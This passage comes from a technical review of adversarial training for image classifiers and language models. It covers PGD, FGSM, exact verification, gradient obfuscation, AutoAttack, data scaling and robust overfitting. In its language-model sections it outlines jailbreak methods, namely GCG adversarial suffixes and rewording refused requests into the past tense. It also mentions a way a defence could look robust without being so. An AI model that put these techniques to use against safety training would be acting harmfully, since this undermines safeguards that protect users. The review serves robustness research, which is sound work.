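PGD takes so much computation that researchers kept returning to the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes one large step instead of several small ones. Mądry and colleagues had found that networks trained with FGSM could have no robustness. Wong and colleagues showed that whether it works depends on small changes to the method. They trained CIFAR10 networks with different versions of FGSM and tested them all using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, at a limit of 8 brightness levels.

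| Attack used in training | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, starting from no change | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

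Wong and colleagues call the failures *catastrophic overfitting*. At some point in training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0% on the training photographs. Missing data can't explain a failure on training data, so this is purely an inner-maximisation error. It is easy to detect by occasionally running PGD on a small batch of training photographs. Stopping training when accuracy dropped left the network in the first row with 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

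Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that without it, the attack changes each value by exactly 0 or $\pm\varepsilon$, so the network never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start does not prevent the collapse at larger $\varepsilon$. It attributes the benefit to a smaller average change, because a single step treats the loss as a straight line, which is more accurate over short distances. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) removed the random start and ran a few batches of PGD whenever the collapse occurred. Training recovered each time, which suggests that the ability to recover matters more than the starting point.

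A rough search for the inner maximum during training recovers most of the benefit, provided someone checks it against a better search. Wong and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that rough solutions are sufficient, but in their table the best single-step network is 4.6 percentage points less robust than the one trained with PGD. Some of that difference may come from training time, since their timings imply that the PGD run made about a third more passes through the data.

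### Comparing PGD with the exact answer

For small networks, a computer can solve the inner problem exactly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this for networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a unit is linear except for one switch between "off" and "on". Let $s$ be its input, known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, let $r$ be its output, and let $a$ be 0 or 1. The unit is then equivalent to

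$$r \ge s, \qquad r \ge 0, \qquad r \le u\,a, \qquad r \le s - l(1-a).$$

These conditions force $r = 0$ when $a = 0$ and $r = s$ when $a = 1$. The whole network becomes a list of linear conditions and switches. A standard solver then either finds an input in $\Delta$ that gives a wrong class a higher score than the right one, or proves that none exists.

The solver is practical only because most units cannot switch within a small $\Delta$. One MNIST network with 4,804 units was trained to lower a provable upper bound on its robust loss. An average of 121 of its units could switch, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. A network of the same design trained adversarially with PGD had 546 switchable units, and the solver took 136 seconds per image.

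Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact adversarial error with the error that PGD found on the same test images. For the following MNIST networks, they determined for every image whether an allowed perturbation could cause a misclassification.

| Training method | $\varepsilon$ | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 0.71 points |
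| Provable bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 points |
| Provable bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 points |
| Provable bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 points |
| Provable bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 points |

PGD missed about 7% of the vulnerable images for the adversarially trained network and about 20% for the network in the last row. It was most likely to miss an image when the smallest change that fooled the network was almost as large as $\varepsilon$ allowed. Only a small part of $\Delta$ then contains such changes, and fewer starting points lead PGD to it. Tjeng and colleagues note that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the limit, so that it looks robust under PGD but is still vulnerable.

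For two CIFAR10 networks trained using a provable bound, the solver timed out on a few images, so the error that PGD missed is known only as a range. It was 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points for the network tested at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ and 0.8 to 1.1 points for the one tested at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

The evidence for adversarially trained networks is more limited. The network with an exact result has two hidden layers of 200 units. For the larger network with 546 switchable units, the solver could establish only that PGD underestimated the robust error by between 0.1 and 3.1 percentage points. Wong and colleagues used the same technique on small MNIST networks with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A network trained with PGD had 97.66% accuracy under a PGD attack, while its exact robust accuracy was 96.7%. For a network trained with a single step, the figures were 97.53% and 96.8%. They could not verify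 either network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ because the calculation became too large.

The error can be larger for other perturbation sets. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change in each pixel value. On three MNIST networks at five attack sizes, a heavy version of PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 10.11% on average compared with the best attack available, and by 50.4% in the worst case.

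### Defences that hide their gradients

A network can also resist PGD because its gradients are useless to the attacker, which researchers call *gradient obfuscation*. For example, rounding every colour value to 0 or 1 before classification makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who doesn't use gradients can still push a value across the rounding threshold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three forms of gradient obfuscation: operations that make gradients missing or wrong, randomness in the network or its input, and long chains of repeated network evaluations that make gradients explode or vanish.

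Such a defence lowers the attacked loss but may leave the exact robust loss unchanged, in which case the whole apparent gain is inner-maximisation error. The problem was widespread in early work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

A defence may be obfuscating its gradients if it withstands attacks with full access to the network but fails against attacks that do not use its gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this a strong indication of obfuscation, because extra access should never make an attacker weaker. Researchers also adopted a checklist of five such signs. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the checklist does not cover every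 case, so a defence can pass all five checks and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

Obfuscation can also happen by accident. PGD usually uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient depends on the probabilities of the wrong classes. If the network's raw score for the correct class is at least 110 higher than for any other, each wrong class has a probability below $10^{-47}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient is then zero, and PGD never moves. Dividing all the scores by 10 would make the gradient nonzero again without changing any of the network's decisions.

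Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero until they rescaled the scores. They proposed a different loss for the attack to climb. With $z_y$ for the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \dots$ for all scores from highest to lowest, it is

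$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves this ratio unchanged, so large scores no longer hide the gradient.

They also replaced PGD's fixed step size with an automatic one. Their version starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and, at set points, halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. After halving, it resumes from the best perturbation found so far. Across 43 image classifiers, average robust accuracy under the automatic version was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the new loss. Compared with the best fixed setting, the automatic step size alone lowered accuracy by about one to two points, depending on the loss, which was a smaller effect than that of changing the loss.

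Croce and Hein's *AutoAttack* combines four attacks: an automatic version of PGD with each of two losses, FAB, and the Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but two of the classifiers, and more than 10% lower for 13.

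Those drops show how weak the original evaluations were, but they don't measure the error of the attack used in training, since many of those evaluations used weaker attacks than were available. The drops also come from a mixture of methods. Croce and Hein describe adversarial training as one of the few approaches that stronger attacks had not defeated, while several of the other defences they tested broke down. For image classifiers trained with PGD, the exact results and the stronger attacks together suggest an error of a few points, though the exact results come from small networks.

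These measurements all date from 2022 or earlier. AutoAttack has since become the usual baseline test for image classifiers, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank models. AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test. A defence with unusual randomness or preprocessing needs an attack designed for that defence.

### Searching over text

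PGD depends on making small changes to the input, but text is made of discrete tokens, so a word like "bomb" can't be changed slightly. There is also no obvious measure of distance for limiting the changes. Inserting "not" changes one token and can reverse the meaning of a request, while translating the request into Swahili changes every token and preserves the meaning. Methods for language models differ mainly in how they get around these two problems.

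HarmBench, the benchmark from which Hu and colleagues took their harmful behaviours, also introduced R2D2, a training method that attacks the text itself. R2D2 uses the suffix attack GCG, which uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries many single replacements and keeps the best. To avoid running GCG from scratch in every training step, R2D2 keeps a pool of attack prompts and improves each by a few GCG steps whenever training uses it. Each prompt therefore builds on earlier optimisation, but some of that optimisation targeted older versions of the model.

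Fu and Wang write the safety part of this method's loss for an attack prompt $\hat x$ as

$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{safe}} \mid \hat x) - \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{harm}} \mid \hat x)\big).$$

The second term is almost zero once the harmful answer is unlikely. At a probability of 0.001 it contributes only 0.001, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss. The basic loss in continuous adversarial training instead uses $\log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{harm}} \mid \cdot)$, which keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. This is why Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs.

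Continuous adversarial training makes the search easy by running PGD on the embeddings. But this solves a different problem, because when the limit on changes is small, the only text in $\Delta$ is the original prompt. A developer could solve the embedding problem exactly, making the formal inner-maximisation error zero, and still see text attacks succeed.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the model. A language model processes its embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of vectors into another. If $h(x)$ is the set of vectors after some layer and $g$ is the rest of the model, the attack searches for the $\delta$ that does most damage to

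$$g\big(h(x) + \delta\big).$$

The hope is that differently worded requests for the same thing are more alike after a few layers than they are as text, so that one small change to the vectors can imitate many rewordings. But some changes to $h(x)$ may not correspond to any input, and the model would then be trained on states it would never reach.

*MixAT* combines text and embedding attacks. It first finds an adversarial rewriting of the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. If $A(x)$ is the set of rewritings that the text attack can produce, the search covers

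$$\bigcup_{x' \in A(x)} \big\{E(x') + \delta : \lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ for each token } i\big\},$$

where $E(x')$ is the list of embeddings of $x'$. This covers more realistic attacks than a single region around the original prompt. Each rewriting could equally count as a new training example.

Nobody can check these searches with an exact solver. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues handled had 107,496 units, while the language models in these experiments have billions of parameters. A stronger attack still gives a lower bound on the error, as it does for images, but only if it searches the same $\Delta$. A GCG suffix may defeat a model trained on embedding attacks because PGD missed the worst embedding, because the suffix lay outside the region PGD searched, or because the training set lacked similar requests, and the attack's success alone does not show which.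 An October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues of attacks adapted to each defence implies that this error has not been eliminated for language models either.

### Why research favours the inner problem

For a given model, example and perturbation set, the attack that finds the higher loss solves the inner problem better. This comparison does not require knowing what inputs the model will receive in use, so Croce and Hein could report that their automatic method beat six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 classifiers when all used cross-entropy. There is no equally simple test for the data-approximation gap, because the target distribution $q$ is unknown.

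Developers can also make progress on the inner problem without new data, by taking more steps, adding restarts or choosing a better loss. The work on single-step training focused on the same problem, but tried to get the same result with less computation.

Public competitions further encouraged researchers to look for stronger attacks on fixed benchmarks. Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited others to attack them, and HarmBench compares attacks on a fixed list of harmful behaviours. A researcher with a stronger attack can show an improvement on such a benchmark within days, but gets no credit on it for finding a kind of request that the list omits.

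Hu and colleagues go further and write that the gap between empirical and population robust risk "remains unaddressed in current methods", which is wrong as a statement about adversarial training in general. In 2020, Croce and Hein already mentioned work that made adversarially trained image classifiers more robust with additional training data or pre-training, and Sehwag and colleagues later trained on generated images for the same purpose.

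The claim is more plausible for language models. R2D2, continuous training and latent training all search around a fixed list of harmful requests. None would add a past-tense version of a request unless the attack happened to produce one. *MixAT* is a partial exception because its text attack supplies new wordings, but only of requests already on the list.

Hu and colleagues also say that standard algorithms "effectively address" the optimisation error, but this claim has less support. It may be true of small changes to embeddings, where PGD works much as it does on images, but no exact measurement confirms it. It is doubtful for text, where, as Fu and Wang point out, searching for jailbreak prompts takes so much computation that it limits the use of adversarial training.

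## Image experiments on missing training data

For language models, the data-approximation gap is hard to measure because nobody can sample from the target distribution. It is easier to measure on image benchmarks such as CIFAR10, whose 10,000 test photographs come from the same collection as its 50,000 training photographs and so can serve as fresh samples. Comparing the results of the same attack on both sets gives an estimate of the gap.

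### The gap between training and test photographs

Yin and colleagues cite an early CIFAR10 network, trained on PGD attacks, whose robust accuracy was about 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images. Schmidt and colleagues found almost the same gap with a wide residual network. Their network classified about 87% of unmodified test images correctly, so most of its failure to generalise appeared only under attack. On MNIST the gap was fairly small, and robust test accuracy was around 90%.

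A gap of 49 points is far larger than the known inner-maximisation error of such networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report accuracy about one point higher under a 40-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) mention a worse case, a network whose accuracy fell from 57.4% to 52.9% when the attacker restarted PGD 1,000 times, though the 52.9% was measured on a tenth of the test set. These differences are lower bounds on the inner error.

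The inner error could also distort the measured gap if PGD worked less well on training photographs than on test photographs. For the true gap to be 10 points instead of the measured 49, PGD would have to miss 39 more points of error on training photographs than on test photographs.

CIFAR10's training and test images come from the same source, so almost all of the measured gap is sampling error. A classifier used on a warehouse camera might also have a large coverage error, but testing on CIFAR10 would not show it.

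### Training sets of different sizes

Sampling error should shrink as the training set grows. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They took random subsets of each training set, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones, and trained networks against PGD on every subset. They attacked the trained networks with 20 steps of PGD. For each subset size and attack size, they kept the best accuracy across network sizes and training attacks, so that poor tuning would not obscure the effect of the data.

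On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more training images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN was large enough for both curves to level off, and ordinary accuracy leveled off with far fewer images. Choosing the best networks by their test results slightly inflates every point on these curves, but it affects both kinds of accuracy.

The number of photographs needed also depends on the network. To try the rounding trick from the Bernoulli model on MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer with a fixed one that computes two numbers for each pixel value $x$:

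$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \varepsilon) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x - (1-\varepsilon)).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, a black pixel gives zero for both, even after an attacker brightens it by $\varepsilon$. Networks with this layer needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. The original network could have learned the same layer, so the change gave it no new abilities but removed the need to learn the layer from examples.

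### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, developers usually train for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can raise the robust test error. They trained a CIFAR10 network for 200 passes through the training set and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, by a factor of ten after 100 and 150 passes. The robust test error dropped to 43.2% soon after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting* and found it on every dataset they tried.

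| Dataset | Limit on each colour value | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of detailed ones. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training networks that other researchers had released. The ImageNet result is much noisier than the others, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points in the final error.

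On CIFAR10, the error on unmodified test photographs fell slightly, from 13.9% when the model was most robust to 13.4% at the end of training, so a developer who watched only ordinary accuracy would miss the problem.

As training continues, the network fits the attacked training photographs better, so the outer optimisation error shrinks. After the first cut in the learning rate, however, further training widens the data-approximation gap by more than it lowers the training risk, so the population robust risk rises.

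Robust overfitting appears only on new photographs, under the same attack used in training. It differs from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, which a stronger attack reveals on the training photographs. Rice and colleagues also saw robust overfitting in single-step training after reducing the step size to avoid catastrophic overfitting, with robust test error rising from 53.7% to 59.8%.

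### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is *early stopping*. The developer sets aside some training photographs, measures the robust error on them during training, and keeps the version of the network with the lowest error. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 photographs and compared early stopping with several other methods on a smaller CIFAR10 network.

| Remedy | Robust test error at the end | Lowest robust test error |
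|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| 500,000 extra photographs | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Cutout hides a random patch of each photograph, and mixup trains on blends of two photographs. Both are standard ways to get more out of a fixed dataset, but neither beat early stopping. Only the extra photographs brought the lowest error well below that of the other remedies. The error of the network trained on them still jumped by several points from one pass to the next, so the developer also needed early stopping to end training when the error was low.

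Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training algorithms. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES without early stopping, its error rose to 50.6%.

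### Rival explanations

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) write in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that the cause of robust overfitting is still debated. They note a widely held belief that the training set is too small for robust learning.

Excess capacity does not explain robust overfitting well. Rice and colleagues found it in networks of every width they trained, and the widest networks had the lowest robust test error, both at their best point and at the end of training. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the rise in error more gradual but did not eliminate it, and they gave a worse best result.

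Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) proposed a more recent explanation in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They found that during training, networks use more of these features until their robustness peaks, and then rely increasingly on features specific to one class.

This describes a change inside the network but does not explain why the training data lead to it. A shortage of photographs could be responsible, since a network can fit a small set by memorising peculiarities of each class. Wrong labels could have a similar effect, because a network can fit a mislabelled photograph only by using some accidental detail. The inequality of More and colleagues gives a reason to take label noise seriously, although it assumes squared error. Limited capacity might also matter, if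 the network cannot represent enough shared features to fit every attacked photograph. Adding photographs is the most direct way to test whether a shortage is responsible.

### Unlabelled photographs

Collecting labelled photographs is expensive, so Carmon and colleagues tested whether unlabelled ones could be used instead. CIFAR10 is a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise CIFAR10's ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else, then used it to pick 50,000 more images from the collection for each of the ten classes. They excluded images close to the CIFAR10 test set.

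Their method, *robust self-training*, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled photographs.
2. Use it to label the new photographs.
3. Train a second network adversarially on both sets.

The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. They attribute this gain to the new photographs. The network's accuracy on unmodified photographs was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%.

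The extra photographs improved robustness only when training included an attack. When Carmon and colleagues used standard training on the same images, accuracy was 96.4% on unmodified test photographs and 0% under PGD. The seven-point gain therefore shows how much extra data helps when training already uses a reasonable attack.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that a weak test attack produced the gain. It used *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. This allows a statistical proof that no change within a certain distance would alter the answer, so the result does not depend on the quality of an attack. With the extra photographs, the share of test photographs with a correct answer and a proof of robustness to changes of 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%.

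Carmon and colleagues could check the labels on SVHN because its extra photographs come with correct ones. They removed these labels and compared three training sets, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Training photographs | Robust accuracy | Accuracy, unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| 604,000 labelled | 86.4% | 97.5% |

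Correct labels for the extra photographs raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Most of the benefit came from training on more images of house numbers, and a modest number of wrong labels did little harm.

### Why rough labels are enough

Carmon and colleagues proved a matching result in the Gaussian model, where each input is its label times a class mean $\mu$, plus noise. A first classifier learns from a few labelled examples and assigns a label $\tilde y_i$ to each of $\tilde n$ unlabelled inputs $x_i$. The final classifier uses the average of $\tilde y_i x_i$ as its weights:

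$$w = \Big(\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\mu + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i\,(\text{noise}_i).$$

The product $\tilde y_i y_i$ is $+1$ if the assigned label is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. If two thirds of the labels are right, its average is $\frac{1}{3}$, so the wrong labels shorten the signal to a third of its length without changing its direction. The noise term shrinks as $\tilde n$ grows. If we ignore a slight dependence between the labels and the noise, the shorter signal needs nine times as many inputs to stand out equally well from the noise.

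Let $n_0$ be the number of labelled examples that gives a reasonable ordinary classifier. Carmon and colleagues showed that $n_0$ labels are also enough for a robust one, given about

$$288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d\,n_0}$$

unlabelled inputs. The corresponding formula for fully labelled data has 4 in place of 288. The additional inputs that robust learning needs in this model can therefore be unlabelled.

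If only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs is relevant and the rest are pure noise, the signal is multiplied by $\alpha$, so the total number of inputs needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. When half the inputs are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many in total. On CIFAR10, robustness still improved noticeably when half of the added images were random ones from the large collection.

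### More images from a worse source

Returns from adding images diminish early. Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the benefit of 500,000, though they warn that tuning problems make the trend hard to judge. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports that increasing the number of added images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points.

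The collection method limits how much a larger set can help. The study ranked the images in the large collection with a CIFAR10 classifier and built each set from the highest-scoring images for each class. A larger set has to include images with lower scores, which are less likely to belong to any CIFAR10 class. As the set grows, its sampling error falls, but its coverage error may rise.

Selecting images better also improved robust accuracy when the number of images stayed the same. Training with the study's own set of 500,000 images gave a robust accuracy of 59.12%, 0.71 points higher than training with the set Carmon and colleagues collected.

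### Generated photographs

A generative model can supply extra training images without a larger collection to search. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used generators trained only on the original training images and reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with a previous best of 57.14% without outside data. Sehwag and colleagues reached 60.60% around the same time with a smaller network.

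Generated images can improve robustness even though the generator has seen only photographs that the classifier could also have used. The generator can help if it has learned how photographs vary and can fill in plausible images between the ones it saw. However, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* found that even unrealistic images made by Gaussian sampling improved robustness, so realism is not the whole explanation. Such images may help by making it harder for the network to memorise its training set.

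*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared images from three generative models. Only the images from a diffusion model prevented robust overfitting, and they were also the closest to the test photographs.

Wang, Pang and colleagues measured most clearly how the number of generated images affects robustness. They trained the same network design for the same number of steps with different numbers of images from a newer diffusion model, and tested the results with AutoAttack. The table below gives results with early stopping in one column and at the end of training in the other.

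| Generated images available | Robust accuracy, early stopping | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting had practically disappeared by 500,000 images. Since the network design stayed the same, this supports the view that a shortage of data drives the overfitting. Label noise is still a possible cause. Once generated images took up most of each batch, the network trained on the original photographs less often in each run and had less opportunity to memorise any wrong labels among them.

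Wang, Pang and colleagues reported a train-test gap of nearly 60 points by the end of training without generated images. That figure must be too high, because the PGD test accuracy was 46.47%, so the gap could be at most 53.5 points. As they added images, the gap shrank because test accuracy rose and training accuracy fell. Training accuracy fell because the network could no longer fit all the training data.

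The paper attributes the leveling off at the end of the table to the network's limited capacity. The length of training also played a part. Each run made the equivalent of 400 passes through 50,000 images, and at most four fifths of those were generated, so no run used more than 16 million generated images. Even when 50 million were available, most were never used. In separate runs with 20 million images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. A larger network with 50 million images and 2,000 passes reached 70.69%.

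### How good the generated images have to be

A diffusion model produces better images when it takes more steps, so researchers can vary image quality while keeping the number of images fixed. Quality is usually measured by the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Using a million generated images each time, Wang, Pang and colleagues obtained robust accuracies of 57.8% at an FID of 35.5, 62.8% at 2.5 and 63.4% at 1.8. All three accuracies were higher than the one obtained without generated images.

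The experiments measured FID against the training photographs. A generator that copied those photographs would score almost perfectly while adding nothing new, so a low FID does not prove that coverage error is small.

Their experiments on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, suggest that generated images improve robust accuracy much more when the generator has learned from more real photographs. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images. Adding a million images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet's own photographs raised it to 23.40%, while using a generator trained on the full ImageNet collection raised it to 31.30%. The two runs with generated images used the same number of images and the same length of training, but generated images made up a larger share of each batch in the second.

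### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of CIFAR10 networks to find out how far more data and larger networks could take adversarial training. The networks had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, and the training sets had between 5 million and 100 million generated images of varying quality. For perfect generated images, their main formula for the loss on attacked test photographs is

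$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the training set grows. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. For imperfect generators, both $B$ and $E$ are larger.

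With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so it had almost no opportunity to memorise them. The loss on each new batch is therefore a fair estimate of the loss on the generator's whole distribution under the same attack. A large difference between that loss and the loss on real photographs would be evidence of coverage error.

In the fitted formula, $E$ was about 0.48 for a perfect generator and 0.56 for one of the best available (FID 1.76). A second version of the formula gave 0.52 and 0.55. Better generators would therefore help somewhat, but most of the remaining loss would persist even with a perfect one.

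The formula also showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their training budgets. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation as the 267-million-parameter network that had reached 70.69%. The best network was trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, though the image generator had been trained on real photographs.

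Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 fast 2024 processors. Their best network took more than $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extends eight or nine orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and could easily be wrong in its details.

### When the attack changes what the image shows

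To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test photographs that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The group judged 727 invalid, meaning that the attacked image no longer clearly showed its original class. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different class, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

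The best network's robust error was 26.3%. Invalid images account for about 7 percentage points of this, and the other 19 are failures on images that people could still recognise. If the people had correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on all 10,000 attacked photographs would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Three people from the research team are a very small sample, and the number of invalid images depends on which network the attacker targets. Still, the finding means that even an ideal classifier would have a population robust risk above zero at a limit of 8/255, because the perturbation set contains some changes that alter what a person sees. A better definition of the perturbation set could remove that part of the risk, but more training data or stronger attacks could not.

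In the controlled comparison by Wang, Pang and colleagues, generated images raised robust accuracy by about 19 points for a network trained to the end. Early stopping without new data would have recovered about 9 of those points, so the images added about 10 beyond early stopping alone. Larger networks, longer training and better generators brought robust accuracy to 73.71%.

### Failures when the distribution is known

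A researcher who creates the data distribution can check whether a model fails on inputs that belong to that distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Spheres*, where the task is to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre. They showed that if a classifier gets even a small share of the points on a sphere wrong, most points on that sphere must be close to an error.

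For example, suppose that a classifier on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions fails on one point in a million. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single round cap. In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is the pole, so the edge of the cap is only about 0.21 from a typical point, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. An attacker who can move a point along the sphere by 0.25 can reach an error from about 80% of starting points.

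A test on 100,000 random points would find no errors about 90% of the time, even though the robust error is 80%. The ordinary error would have to be below one in $10^{15}$ to bring the robust error down to 1%. This geometry holds for every classifier, including adversarially trained ones, so adversarial training can help only by making the ordinary error extremely small or by keeping the errors in a compact region.

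Schmidt and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data explains why networks struggle with the spheres. Only the distance from the centre matters in this task, so they conjecture that the cause is the kind of functions networks learn. In their own Gaussian model, by contrast, more examples solve the problem. Nobody knows whether real photographs are more like the spheres or the Gaussian model.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used synthetic images for which they knew the full range of realistic variation. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave this range because the attacker adds patterns that no realistic image contains. An attacker restricted to the range still found errors. Adversarial training against these realistic changes improved accuracy on unmodified images, as one would expect if the errors came from gaps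 in the training set. A network can be robust to realistic changes but not to unrealistic pixel changes, or the reverse.

Madan and colleagues applied the same idea to object recognition in *Adversarial Examples Within the Training Distribution*. They rendered images of three-dimensional objects, which gave them control over the scene, and used a gradient-free evolutionary search to look for failures within the range of the training data. The search found images that networks misclassified even though the images came from the training distribution. The experiments used ordinary object-recognition networks, so they do not show how many such failures would remain after adversarial training.

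## Tests of released language models on reworded and translated requests

Language models have no equivalent of CIFAR10's test photographs, so researchers take requests that a released model refuses, reword them in a particular way, and count how many the model then answers. Developers seldom publish their safety-training data, but a large increase in answered requests suggests that the data did not cover that kind of wording.

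### Requests in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2025) changed only the grammar of harmful requests, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, into questions about the past. The researchers tried each request 20 times, with a newly generated wording each time, and counted it as broken if any of the answers was harmful. Two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, and a simple rule-based check judged the answers separately.

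The table gives the percentage of requests broken. The direct and future-tense columns use the GPT-4 judge.

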